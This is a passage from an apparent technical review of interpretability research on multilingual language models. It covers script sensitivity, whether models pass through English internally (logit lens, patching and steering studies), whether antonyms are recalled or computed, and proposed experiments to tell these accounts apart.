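Serbian is the clearest case because its speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and each letter in one corresponds almost exactly to a letter or pair of letters in the other. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared 30 sentences written in both scripts, using five Gemma 3 models. The two versions of a sentence share no tokens, yet the features they activated overlapped by 0.58 on average (intersection over union), compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts.

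The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model (270 million parameters) to 0.65 in the largest (27 billion), while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. On average, changing the script altered the features slightly less than paraphrasing the sentence did, but not in the smallest model. Small models may therefore be more sensitive to script, which matters for the results on "men" because they come from even smaller models. Karne did not intervene on the shared features, so the study doesn't establish that they affect the output.

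Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They converted text in Hindi and other languages to Latin letters and looked for neurons and features associated with each version. The sets for the original and romanised text usually overlapped by less than 0.3, and the romanised sets shared almost nothing with the English sets. The pattern also held in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

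The two results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Karne included every active feature. Verma and colleagues first selected units with low entropy across languages, which by design excludes features for meanings that many languages share. They also romanised the text automatically, so the spellings may have been unfamiliar, whereas both Serbian alphabets are in everyday use. The larger models translated romanised text reasonably well despite the low overlap, so a model can recover the meaning of a romanised word even when it activates few of the language-specific units that the original script activates.

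Those units still affect the output. When Verma and colleagues set the neurons specific to Hindi in Devanagari to their average English activations, Llama 3.2 1B switched to fluent English. An antonym prompt could likewise fail at the last step, with the model answering in English.

Familiar spelling may matter more than token count. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B in Marathi whether two names belonged to the same person, changing only the script of the names. The model recognised 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin script but 8.5% in Devanagari. Automatic romanisation reduced the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 but did not reliably improve accuracy. The usual Latin spelling raised accuracy to the Latin-script level, but the automatic systems produced that spelling for fewer than 5% of names.

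Much of the problem was that Qwen answered "no" too readily. In a separate test on Devanagari names, adding a constant to its preference for "yes" raised accuracy, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, from 52.5% to 87.9%. The model had most of the information it needed, but its bias toward "no" often kept it from answering correctly. A similar bias could explain the copying failure, so a researcher should record the logit of "women" as well as the top-ranked word.

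A model can find the right word but write it in the wrong script. In *The Latin Substrate* (2026), Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues identified attention heads in late layers of Llama 3.1 8B that influence whether the output is in Latin letters. They gave the model romanised Hindi and replaced the outputs of five heads with the same heads' outputs for that text in Devanagari. The answers switched to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts when they did this for every generated token, and on 36% when they did it only for the first. Heads found with Hindi and Arabic also worked in most of the other languages they tried, including Urdu and Russian.

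Gurgurov and colleagues also found that when models convert words from one non-Latin script to another, romanised pieces of the answer often appear in the upper layers first. When asked in Hindi for the opposite of छोटा ("small"), a model that fails at this point might output "bada", which is the right word, बड़ा ("big"), in Latin letters. Scoring against a list that contains only बड़ा would count this as a failure to find the opposite.

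Harrasse and colleagues report feature overlaps that don't fit their stated definition of a language-specific feature. In their 90% model, the features specific to Chinese and to Arabic overlap by 86.6%, and those specific to French and to German by 78.1%, which seems to make script unimportant. Under that definition, a feature is specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences on which it is active are in that language. It can meet this condition for two languages only when its activity is split exactly in half between them, so large overlaps should be impossible.

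The antonym prompt would be easy to run in Serbian, which is written in two alphabets. `Suprotno od "mali" je "` and `Супротно од "мали" је "` are the same sentence, with "veliki" and "велики" as the expected answers. If a model failed only in Cyrillic, a researcher could copy the operand's features from the Latin prompt into the Cyrillic one. Hindi and Urdu would be a useful second test because they share the everyday words for "small" and "big" but write them in different scripts.

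Script still causes errors in much stronger models, sometimes for mundane reasons. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested Claude 4.7 Opus as an agent on 939 tasks in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, and it failed 88 of them for reasons related to script. In more than half of these failures, the agent mishandled inconsistent scripts in the data it was working with.

### Comparison with questions that need two facts

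Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, a paper from the AAAI conference, studied questions that a model answers in English but not in another language. Asked for the capital of Anna Faris's country of citizenship, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Washington" in English. In Italian, it answered "Toronto". The trace for the Italian question contained neurons for Canada where the English one had neurons for America. (Toronto isn't the capital of Canada either, so the model went wrong at both steps.)

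When the researchers amplified the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons equally strongly, the Italian answer became "Washington". As with "men" in Arabic, the model could answer correctly once the right features were strong enough. But Sun and colleagues trace the failure to attention. Of the ten most important heads, 70% were the same in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic, and they argue that such shared heads pick up the wrong information in some languages.

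To repair this, they fine-tuned only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese examples. Average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, and accuracy in Japanese doubled to 20.3%. Training 100 of the least important heads instead raised the average to 17.6%, about two thirds of that gain, so much of the improvement came from the extra training and not from the choice of heads. Accuracy in English started at only 23%, so the correct English answer to the Anna Faris question is not typical.

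The antonym failures could have a similar cause. If the attention heads in the Arabic prompt don't detect the request for an opposite, the men-and-women features would receive too little input and the model would copy instead. The graphs of Harrasse and colleagues can't show this because they hold attention patterns fixed. Comparing how the same heads score the operand in the English and Arabic prompts would show whether the features themselves are weak or receive too little input from attention.

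## Testing whether the model passes through English

Some of the errors that Lu and colleagues traced looked like failed internal translations from English. This fits the English pivot hypothesis, that a model handles other languages by passing through English or something close to it. Under this hypothesis, a model given the French antonym prompt would go from "petit" to "small" to "big", and then to "grand".

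When given a task in a language other than English, AI agents often translate it into English and write out their plan in English before they answer. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that removing the English from this written reasoning made three of four models behave less consistently across languages, and that the fourth used English least. The antonym prompt asks for a single word, so any English step would have to take place in the model's activations, where it is much harder to identify than in written reasoning, which researchers can read and edit.

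### Three claims about English

"Passing through English" can mean at least three things:

- The model forms the English word first. It arrives at "big" and converts this to "grand", or to 大, the Chinese word for "big".
- The model uses the same concept of bigness in every language, but this concept lies closer to the English word than to the others.
- English is only the default output. The middle layers favour no language, and the last steps produce English unless something in the prompt calls for another language.

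For the French and Chinese antonym prompts, the claims make different predictions about two interventions:

| Claim | Removing the English word from the middle layers | Inserting features from English prompts instead of French or Chinese ones |
|---|---|---|
| English word first | The model loses "grand" and 大 | English features work best |
| Concepts closest to English | The answers survive | English features work best |
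| English as default output | The answers survive | All work about equally well |

Suppressing the signals for French or Chinese is less informative, because the model would probably answer "big" under all three claims.

Word order also predicts where the English word "big" could first appear, which is at "petit" in the French prompt and at 反义词 ("antonym") in the Chinese one.

The first claim also predicts mistakes in which the model confuses two senses of an English word. The French "léger" means "light" in weight, so its opposite is "lourd" ("heavy"). A model that converted "léger" to the English word "light" might sometimes take "dark" as the opposite and answer "sombre". Such mistakes would be good evidence for an English step. Their absence would be only weak evidence against one, since the model could keep track of the intended sense along with the English word.

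### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

Most evidence for an English pivot comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the residual stream after an earlier layer *i*:

$$p^{(i)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, N(r^{(i)})\right)$$

Here *N* is the normalisation that the model uses before its output layer, and each row of $W_U$ is the output vector of one token. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. This calculation works at any layer because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions throughout the model.

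Suppose that the lens shows "big" midway through the French antonym prompt and "grand" at the end. It looks as if the model has translated "big" into "grand", but a small example shows how the same readings can arise without any English step. Let the residual stream have just two coordinates, one for bigness and one for language, with positive values for French and negative values for English. Let the output vectors be

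$$u_{\text{big}} = (1.2,\, -1), \qquad u_{\text{grand}} = (1,\, 1)$$

"Big" has a slightly larger first coordinate, as might happen in a model trained mostly on English. Now take three possible states:

| State | Score of "big" | Score of "grand" | Lens shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigness, no language: (5, 0) | 6 | 5 | "big" (73%) |
| Bigness and French: (5, 2) | 4 | 7 | "grand" (95%) |
| Bigness and English: (5, −2) | 8 | 3 | "big" (99%) |

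The lens shows "big" turning into "grand" in a model that goes from the first state to the second, even though that model never represents anything as English. It also shows "big" in a model that starts from the third state and does represent English. The lens identifies the output vector that best matches the state, but it doesn't show which part of the state the later layers use.

The lens also doesn't show anything in the residual stream that doesn't affect the immediate prediction, even if later layers depend on it. In the French prompt, the token "grand" alone doesn't identify the language, because "grand" is also an English word. The Chinese prompt avoids this ambiguity.

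### English words in the middle layers

Chris Wendler, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues made the question prominent in 2024 with *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They applied the logit lens to the three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), whose training data was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. The main task was to translate a word after four examples, as in `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "`, where 中文 means "Chinese". The other tasks were to repeat a word or fill in a word missing from a sentence.

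Although neither language in the "fleur" prompt is English, the lens showed "flower" before 花, the correct Chinese answer. In the 70B model, the lens gave nearly random tokens for the first 40 of the 80 layers. The English word then dominated until about layer 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten layers. English also tended to come first when the model only had to repeat a word, except in Chinese, where the probabilities of the English and Chinese words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation may explain the exception, since all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

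The researchers also measured how closely the residual stream lined up with the output vectors of all tokens, compared with how closely those vectors lined up with one another. On their scale, this stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so much of the middle-layer state was irrelevant to the next token. They proposed that this state represents concepts with a bias towards English, which is the second of the three claims. They did not conclude that Llama-2 translates through English words.

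Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argued for a stronger role for English. They had four models continue sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the lens to check whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared inside the model. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on the most languages. The rate was usually higher for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. For example, when Llama wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English, but no English equivalents of the French articles.

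Schut and colleagues also intervened on the models, which makes their case stronger than one based on the logit lens alone. They calculated a steering vector from sentences about a topic, such as animals, and added it to the residual stream to make a model mention that topic. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language and a vector from that language was available. They take this as evidence that the models choose the topic words in English.

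The result is evidence that English has an advantage over other languages inside these models, but it doesn't show that they form the English word first. The vectors contain the topic as well as the language, and a model that is better at English may produce a more accurate vector for "animal" from English sentences. The steered model would then be using the concept, not an English word.

### Readings that depend on the method

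Since the logit lens uses the model's own output layer, it could exaggerate how English the middle layers are. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested this in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* by applying several methods, including the logit lens, to the same internal states. Another method compared each state with clusters of states from texts in each candidate language, without using the output layer.

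The cluster method gave more weight to the language of the task and less to English than the logit lens did. The gap was especially clear in models of intermediate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1, between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. Training also mattered. On translation prompts that involved no English, the logit lens gave English words a high probability in Llama-2, a lower one in Aya-23 and the lowest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Bayazit and colleagues say that their results can't settle which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's "latent language" directly.

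The lens doesn't always show English. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), it showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers of the model CAT-Thinking, and many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3 and Swallow.

Newer lenses are fitted on sample texts to convert a middle-layer state into one that the output layer can read. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Readout Prism* that the language of those texts can change the result. They applied two lenses to the same layer 26 state of Qwen3.5-9B, taken from a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK. The lens fitted on English texts gave "London", and the one fitted on Chinese texts gave 伦敦, the Chinese name.

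In another model, Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top token on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on at most 10%. This shows that a single state can support both an English and a Chinese reading. It doesn't directly undermine the results for Llama-2, because the ordinary logit lens isn't fitted to any texts.

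He and colleagues also broke the output vectors down into shared features. In the London example, the same feature contributed most to both words. At that layer, the two lenses' top tokens had the same top contributing feature on 75% of prompts. If the antonym prompt works similarly, "big" and 大 could be decoded from the same representation.

### Moving a concept without its language

Activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another, tests what the model uses. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used it on Llama 2 7B with two translation prompts. One asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the other for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

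| Layer of the copy | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copy changed the language but not the concept. The model had evidently represented the output language at this position before it represented the concept. But this order alone doesn't show that the concept is independent of language, because the model could have a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages.

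To test this, Dumas and colleagues took the states at the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts and averaged them. If each state is the sum of a shared concept *c* and a language part $l_k$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(c + l_k) = c + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} l_k$$

Averaging the states across languages keeps the concept intact and blurs the language parts together. If concept and language were inseparable, the model should be unable to use the average. But inserting the average in place of "lemon" made the model more likely to give the Chinese word for "book" than inserting the state from a single prompt did. The same improvement appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B, where the lens had shown a long English phase.

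None of the five averaged languages was English, so the model doesn't need an English word as input to the shared concept. It could still form an English word before answering, and *c* could lie close to English. The experiment is strong evidence for shared concepts, but it doesn't rule out either of the first two claims.

Representations of grammar are also shared across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B have features for number, gender and tense that many languages share. When they removed only these multilingual features, the accuracy of classifiers that identify these properties dropped to near chance across languages. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of why models sometimes switch language in the middle of a response, describes one process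 that keeps the response in the target language and another that represents meaning.

This sharing doesn't require English, since the model trained without English had it too. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, the paper on that model, uses "pivot language" for the shared representation in multilingual models, so a "pivot" in this literature is not always English.

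### An English signal that arrives before the content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, came closer to a direct test. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt. As a control, they copied the residual stream from a successful prompt about a different sentence, which could supply a language but not the right content.

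In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying from prompts that asked for English had little effect before layer 15. At layer 16, it switched most outputs to English, but copying from the wrong sentence worked just as well. Copying from the right sentence was clearly better only from layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, which involved no translation, copying from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question gave about 26%, roughly chance.

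Switches to other target languages took effect later, mostly at layers 22–24, and less reliably. The most successful, from Khmer to Chinese, changed the language of only 44% of outputs. Switching between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, which are closely related, changed only 12%. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, with English first, then content, then the final language, although the first two stages were harder to separate in Llama.

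Qian and Scherrer interpret the first stage as a default English signal. In the control, a copy from any sentence can supply this signal, so it is not the English translation of a particular word. But the copies came from prompts for English output. The experiment shows when a request for English takes effect, and is weaker evidence that the model also goes through an English stage when the prompt is for Chinese output.

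The order is also consistent with the first claim. If English is in place at layer 16, the content arrives at layer 17 and Chinese replaces English around layer 24, the model could be representing an English word in between. The results for Llama 2 7B suggest otherwise, because the request for Italian took effect before the concept arrived, leaving no obvious need for an English word. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the order may vary between models or tasks.

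The experiment also suggests that a feature-based trace could miss much of what sets the output to English. Copying the whole state at the layer where the switch occurs put 76–97% of Gemma's outputs into English. When the researchers instead used three to seven hand-checked language features per layer from a sparse dictionary, the share of English outputs stayed at its normal level of 0–5%.

### English as the default output of Claude 3.5 Haiku

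The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku support the third claim best. The features for size, antonyms and "say large" are mostly shared across languages, but many "say large" features affect the English words more strongly than their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that promote a word in one language.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the English quotation mark had a weak and mixed direct effect on the "say large" features, although one would expect it to activate features that promote English words. Its main effect seems to be double inhibition, in which it suppresses features that would otherwise suppress "large". The clearest example is a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and makes them less likely in other languages, especially English.

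Suppose that the "say large" features add 6 to the logit of "large" and 4 to that of "grand". For each unit of activation, the Romance feature subtracts 2 from "large" and adds 2 to "grand". On the English prompt, the quotation-mark feature lowers the Romance feature from 1 to 0.2. With these invented numbers, the logits are:

| Activation of the Romance feature | "large" | "grand" |
|---|---|---|
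| 1 (not suppressed) | 4 | 6 |
| 0.2 (suppressed by the English quotation mark) | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 0 (no Romance signal at all) | 6 | 4 |

The quotation mark raises "large" by 1.6 indirectly, through two negative effects that multiply to give a positive one: (−0.8) × (−2) = 1.6. In the last row, "large" is already ahead with no language signal. English is the default in the sense that its answer stays ahead unless another language competes with it, while the French answer gets ahead only with active support.

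This is why Lindsey and colleagues call the middle features multilingual but describe English as the default output. The concept is the same on all three prompts, and the advantage for English comes from how that concept connects to words. This could also explain the logit lens results. If "say large" features write a vector that matches "large" more closely than it matches "grand", a lens applied just after them will show the English word on a French prompt, even though the model has not translated anything.

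The evidence for this default consists mainly of link strengths in graphs for one pair of words. Two interventions on other models are consistent with it. Gemma-2 switched to English when Hanna and colleagues suppressed its Spanish features, although pushing those features well below zero may itself have favoured English. Llama-3.1-70B was more likely to answer in English when Schut and colleagues blended its states from a German and an English question about a capital city.

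### An experiment on the antonym prompt

To separate the first claim from the other two, a researcher could remove the English part of the middle-layer state and check whether "grand" survives. Let *e* be a vector of length 1 that points from French words towards their English equivalents. Removing it from the residual stream gives

$$r' = r - (r \cdot e)\,e$$

In the two-coordinate example, *e* would be (0, −1). The state with an English part, (5, −2), would become (5, 0), and the state without one would stay the same. The model should now fail to produce "grand" if the later layers were translating the word "big", but should still produce it if they were using the concept.

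It would be safer to compute *e* by averaging the differences between output vectors for word pairs such as "hot" and "chaud" or "fast" and "rapide" than by subtracting the average state on French prompts from the average on English ones. If both kinds of prompt pass through English, the subtraction cancels the shared English part and *e* misses it. The word pairs should not include "small" or "big", so that removing *e* doesn't also remove the meaning of the answer.

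The researcher would apply the change in every layer where the lens shows "big" and at every position from the operand onwards, since the model might form the English word in one place and copy it to another. The test needs two controls. Removing a random direction of the same size should have little effect on the French prompt. Removing *e* just before the output layer on the English prompt should make "big" less likely. If it doesn't, *e* doesn't capture English well enough for the test to be informative.

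If the model still answers "grand", either the concept itself is biased towards English or only the output is. The published swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku can't distinguish these possibilities, because the new synonym and temperature features all came from English prompts. A fairer test would take the features for "hot" from an English prompt and from a French one, insert each set at 小 in the Chinese prompt, and find the lowest strength at which the answer changes to "cold". Since both sets come from outside Chinese, neither would have the advantage of matching the prompt's language.

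If the English features consistently needed less strength, that would support the second claim. Equal strengths would favour the third. The researcher should use only words for which the model answers the English and French prompts with similar confidence. Otherwise, the English features might work better just because the model has learned the English word better.

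## Judging whether the model looks up or reasons

A model could use the same concept of smallness in every language and still retrieve "big" from memory. There are at least three ways in which it could arrive at the answer:

- Recall of a word pair. The model has stored "big" as the word that goes with "small", and separately "grand" as the word that goes with "petit".
- An operation on a concept. The model converts the word into a concept, applies an operation that works for many concepts, and converts the result into a word of the output language.
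- Inference through intermediate conclusions. The model works out something that is in neither the question nor the answer, and uses it to find the answer. It might conclude that "small" describes the low end of a scale of size, and then look for a word for the high end.

Lookup means retrieving a stored result by its key, as one finds a phone number under a name. Reasoning here means deriving the answer from at least one intermediate conclusion. Recalling a word pair is therefore lookup, but an operation on a concept could be lookup too. The model might store one entry that links smallness to bigness and another that links heat to cold. These entries would work in every language, but they would still be memorised. Alternatively, the model might compute the opposite, for instance by reversing a concept's position on a scale, which requires no separate entry for each pair.

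### Opposites as stored associations

The best argument for recall is that opposites often appear together. In *Contexts of antonymous adjectives*, Charles and Miller (1989) argued that people learn to associate opposites because the two words occur relatively often in the same sentence. Another theory was that people associate them because either word would fit in the same sentences, but Charles and Miller found in a sorting task that the contexts of opposites are easy to tell apart.

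Justeson and Katz (1991), in *Co-occurrences of Antonymous Adjectives and Their Contexts*, checked this in the Brown Corpus, a collection of one million words of English text. "Large" occurs in 347 of its 54,717 sentences and "small" in 504. If the words were independent, the expected number of sentences containing both would be

$$\frac{347 \times 504}{54{,}717} \approx 3.2$$

The actual number was 26, about eight times as many. The ratio was similar across 35 pairs of common opposites (8.6). The two words usually filled the same slot in a repeated phrase, as in "a good year for wine and a bad year for wheat". Sentences like this train a language model directly to predict opposites, because "bad" is a likely next word after "a good year for wine and a".

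Opposites also prompt each other in word-association tests, in which people give the first word that comes to mind. Justeson and Katz describe tests by the psychologist James Deese with 278 common adjectives. In 34 pairs, all of them opposites, each word was the most frequent response to the other. These pairs included "large" and "small" as well as "big" and "little", but not "big" and "small". Charles and Miller found that "big" and "small" did not occur in the same sentence substantially more often than expected by chance.

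This fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference for "large" over "big", but the association might affect only the choice of word, after the model has arrived at the concept of bigness.

Association explains antonym completion less well for rarer words. For about 200 of Deese's 278 adjectives, the most frequent response was apparently not an opposite, and people tended to respond to less common adjectives with nouns, such as "decision" for "administrative". Some words, such as "table" and "chair", also appear together without being opposites. A model that had learned only which words go together could not distinguish a request for an antonym from a request for a synonym. GPT-J also rarely produced the opposite when a prompt only named a word, so the association alone was too weak to determine its output.

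People agree more on the opposites of some words than others. Jones, Paradis and colleagues (2007), in *Googling for 'opposites'*, list the opposites that 50 people gave when asked. For "large", 48 said "small". For "dull", 28 said "bright", 10 "exciting" and 8 "interesting". Paradis, Willners and Jones (2009), in *Good and bad opposites*, argue that speakers store a small core of pairs in memory, such as "slow" and "fast", while other opposites depend more on meaning and context. A language model could well combine recall and computation in a similar way.

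### How much storage a shared operation saves

Storing every answer separately takes a lot of entries when there are many languages. Suppose a model handles 20 operations (antonym, synonym, plural and so on) on 1,000 concepts in 10 languages. If it stores every combination, it needs

$$20 \times 1{,}000 \times 10 = 200{,}000$$

entries. If it instead maps concepts to concepts once, it needs 20,000 entries for the operations. Each language also needs a dictionary from words to concepts and another from concepts to words, which adds 10,000 entries for input and 10,000 for output:

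$$20{,}000 + 10{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 40{,}000$$

With only one language, the shared arrangement is slightly larger (22,000 entries against 20,000), because the dictionaries add entries without saving any. With two languages, it is smaller (24,000 against 40,000). The difference is greatest if the question and the answer can be in different languages. Ten languages then give 100 combinations, so separate storage takes two million entries, while the shared arrangement still takes 40,000.

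These numbers don't show which arrangement a model learns. Its weights aren't divided into entries, and even 200,000 entries would be few for a model with billions of weights. Sharing may matter more for training than storage. If all languages use the same link from smallness to bigness, training on English text can strengthen that link for Arabic too. With separate entries, the model would have to learn the Arabic pair from Arabic text.

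The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku are evidence against the model storing separate word pairs for each language, but a lookup table with concepts as keys would produce the same results. Replacing "small" with "hot" would change the key, replacing "antonym" with "synonym" would select a different table, and replacing the language features would select a different output dictionary. A procedure that computes opposites would also produce these results, so the swaps can't distinguish a stored answer from a computed one.

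### Linear maps from a word to its opposite

Another way to approach the question is to ask how complicated the step from a word to its opposite is. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map per relation, plus a constant, could stand in for most of GPT-J's layers:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

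Here *s* is the residual stream at the operand after an early or middle layer, and *o* is the final state from which the model predicts the answer. *W* describes how *o* responds to small changes in *s*, averaged over eight example words. This method tends to underestimate the response, and the factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for that.

They measured two things. Faithfulness is how often the map predicts the same token as the full model for new words. Causality is how often the researchers can use the inverse of *W* to edit *s* so that the model gives a different answer of their choice. The results for antonyms were in between those for other relations:

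| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Adjective to antonym | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Company to CEO | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The scores cover only the adjectives that GPT-J answered correctly, about 64 of the 100. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that faithfulness can be misleadingly high when the model and the map both repeat one default answer. Such repetition can't explain the antonym result, because the 100 adjectives have 95 different antonyms.

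Hernandez and colleagues used 243 dimensions for their edit, and they chose the layer and the number of dimensions that worked best. This may explain why the causality score looks inconsistent with the experiments on Gemma-3-4B, where exchanging one direction per word rarely changed the antonym.

A linear map sounds more like a rule than a table, but it can be either. Let $s_i$ be the vectors for a list of words and $o_i$ the vectors for their opposites, and define

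$$W = \sum_i o_i\, s_i^{\top}$$

If the $s_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, multiplying *W* by the vector for "small" gives the vector for "big", because all the other terms are zero. This matrix is a lookup table, and it would also pass the test on new words. A linear map responds to small changes in the same way everywhere, so eight examples would be enough to recover the whole table.

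The result counts against one kind of lookup table in GPT-J's later layers, in which each word has its own unit, active only on that word. With such a table, the response measured at "hot" would give no information about the unit for "small". For antonyms, Hernandez and colleagues took *s* after layer 8, so the model could still have done a lookup earlier. They found that maps from the raw embeddings were much less faithful across relations, so the early layers add information that the map needs.

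Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, examined what this information might be. They estimated what the model OLMo-3-7B was ready to output about a person, country or other entity after the neutral phrase "is known for". Across 28 relations, the linear map tended to be more faithful when the model's own answer, correct or not, ranked higher in this estimate (a correlation of 0.74). They conclude that a linear map's success depends largely on what the subject's representation already contains.

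Rohweder and colleagues left out relations between adjectives because "small is known for" makes little sense. If their conclusion also holds for antonyms, the representation of "small" would already contain "big" before the model processed any request for an opposite, and the operation would only select it. This would fit the Chinese prompt, in which the request comes after 小.

Linear maps may themselves result from association. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two terms in each fact appeared together in training data. In the OLMo models, the average count for a relation had a 0.82 correlation with causality. They tested only factual relations, but "large" and "small" appear together so often that the same might apply to them.

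*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) provides better evidence for a general operation. Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the words of every other relation. The maps for adjective antonyms and noun antonyms worked on each other's words, so the mapping is apparently not tied to one part of speech. They interpret most maps as extracting a broad property, such as the country associated with a city or a dish. This interpretation fits antonyms less naturally, because "big" and "cold" share no obvious property.

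The figures for GPT-J may not hold for other models. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fit of linear maps varies between models and layers, and that rephrasing the relation affects some cases more than others.

### Addition and the capital of Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition shows how a lookup can be part of a more general procedure. When the model adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a memorised addition table for single digits. The table has only 100 combinations of last digits, but together with a path that estimates the sum's rough size, it can cover all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

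The same feature is active in texts that contain no explicit addition. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the right year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model evidently looks up the last digit, but it uses the lookup wherever the context calls for addition. A table of opposites that uses concepts as keys could be just as widely useful.

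A looked-up result can also be an intermediate conclusion. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27, features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication.

The prompt about Dallas has the same structure. Texas is in neither the question nor the answer, but the model uses it to get from one to the other. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and hardly changed the Texas features. Arora and colleagues found a similar step in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where small sets of neurons map a city to its state. Each step is probably a recalled fact, so the inference here consists of two lookups in a row.

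The antonym graphs contain no intermediate step comparable to Texas in the Dallas example. Size is part of the meaning of "small", and the "say large" features already represent the answer. The "predict size" features in the French graph come closest, but their effect is weak. The evidence therefore favours an operation on a concept over inference for this prompt, although these graphs would not show an intermediate step inside the attention heads.

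A model can find the opposite as an intermediate step when the task requires another step after it. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 (3B) English words and asked for the Spanish word for the opposite, for example "auténtico" ("authentic") for "bogus". They applied the logit lens to the cases the model answered correctly, and in nearly all of them the English antonym appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish one. But when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared.

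The logit lens may show an English word when the model represents only the concept, but in either case the model had reversed the meaning before it produced the Spanish word. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that such intermediate results were less common in tasks where adding a fixed vector to the input approximates the answer well. A fixed vector approximates opposites poorly, so it makes sense that the model took two steps.

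### Tests that could separate the possibilities

The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku used only "small" and "hot", and the Llama study used six common adjectives. Neither shows what happens with words for which a stored pair is unlikely or misleading. The following prompts would test this:

| Test | Prompt | Answer if the model recalls word pairs | Answer if it works on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | The opposite of "gargantuan" is " | Unpredictable | tiny |
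| New word | A "veltish" box fits inside a thimble. The opposite of "veltish" is " | Unpredictable | big, huge |
| Ambiguous word | The suitcase is light. The opposite of "light" here is " | Possibly "dark" | heavy |
| Double opposite | The opposite of the opposite of "rapid" is " | slow | fast, rapid |
| Negation | The soup is not hot. It is | cold | cold, warm |

A researcher testing rare words has to know whether each pair occurred in the training text, which is possible with models such as OLMo, whose training data is public. Merullo and colleagues searched about two trillion tokens of that data for the facts they studied and released the tool they used. A researcher could use it to find opposites that never appear together. If the model completed one of these pairs correctly, it could not have retrieved a stored word pair. It could still have used a table of concepts, because the vector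 for "gargantuan" is probably close to the vector for "huge" and could retrieve the same entry.

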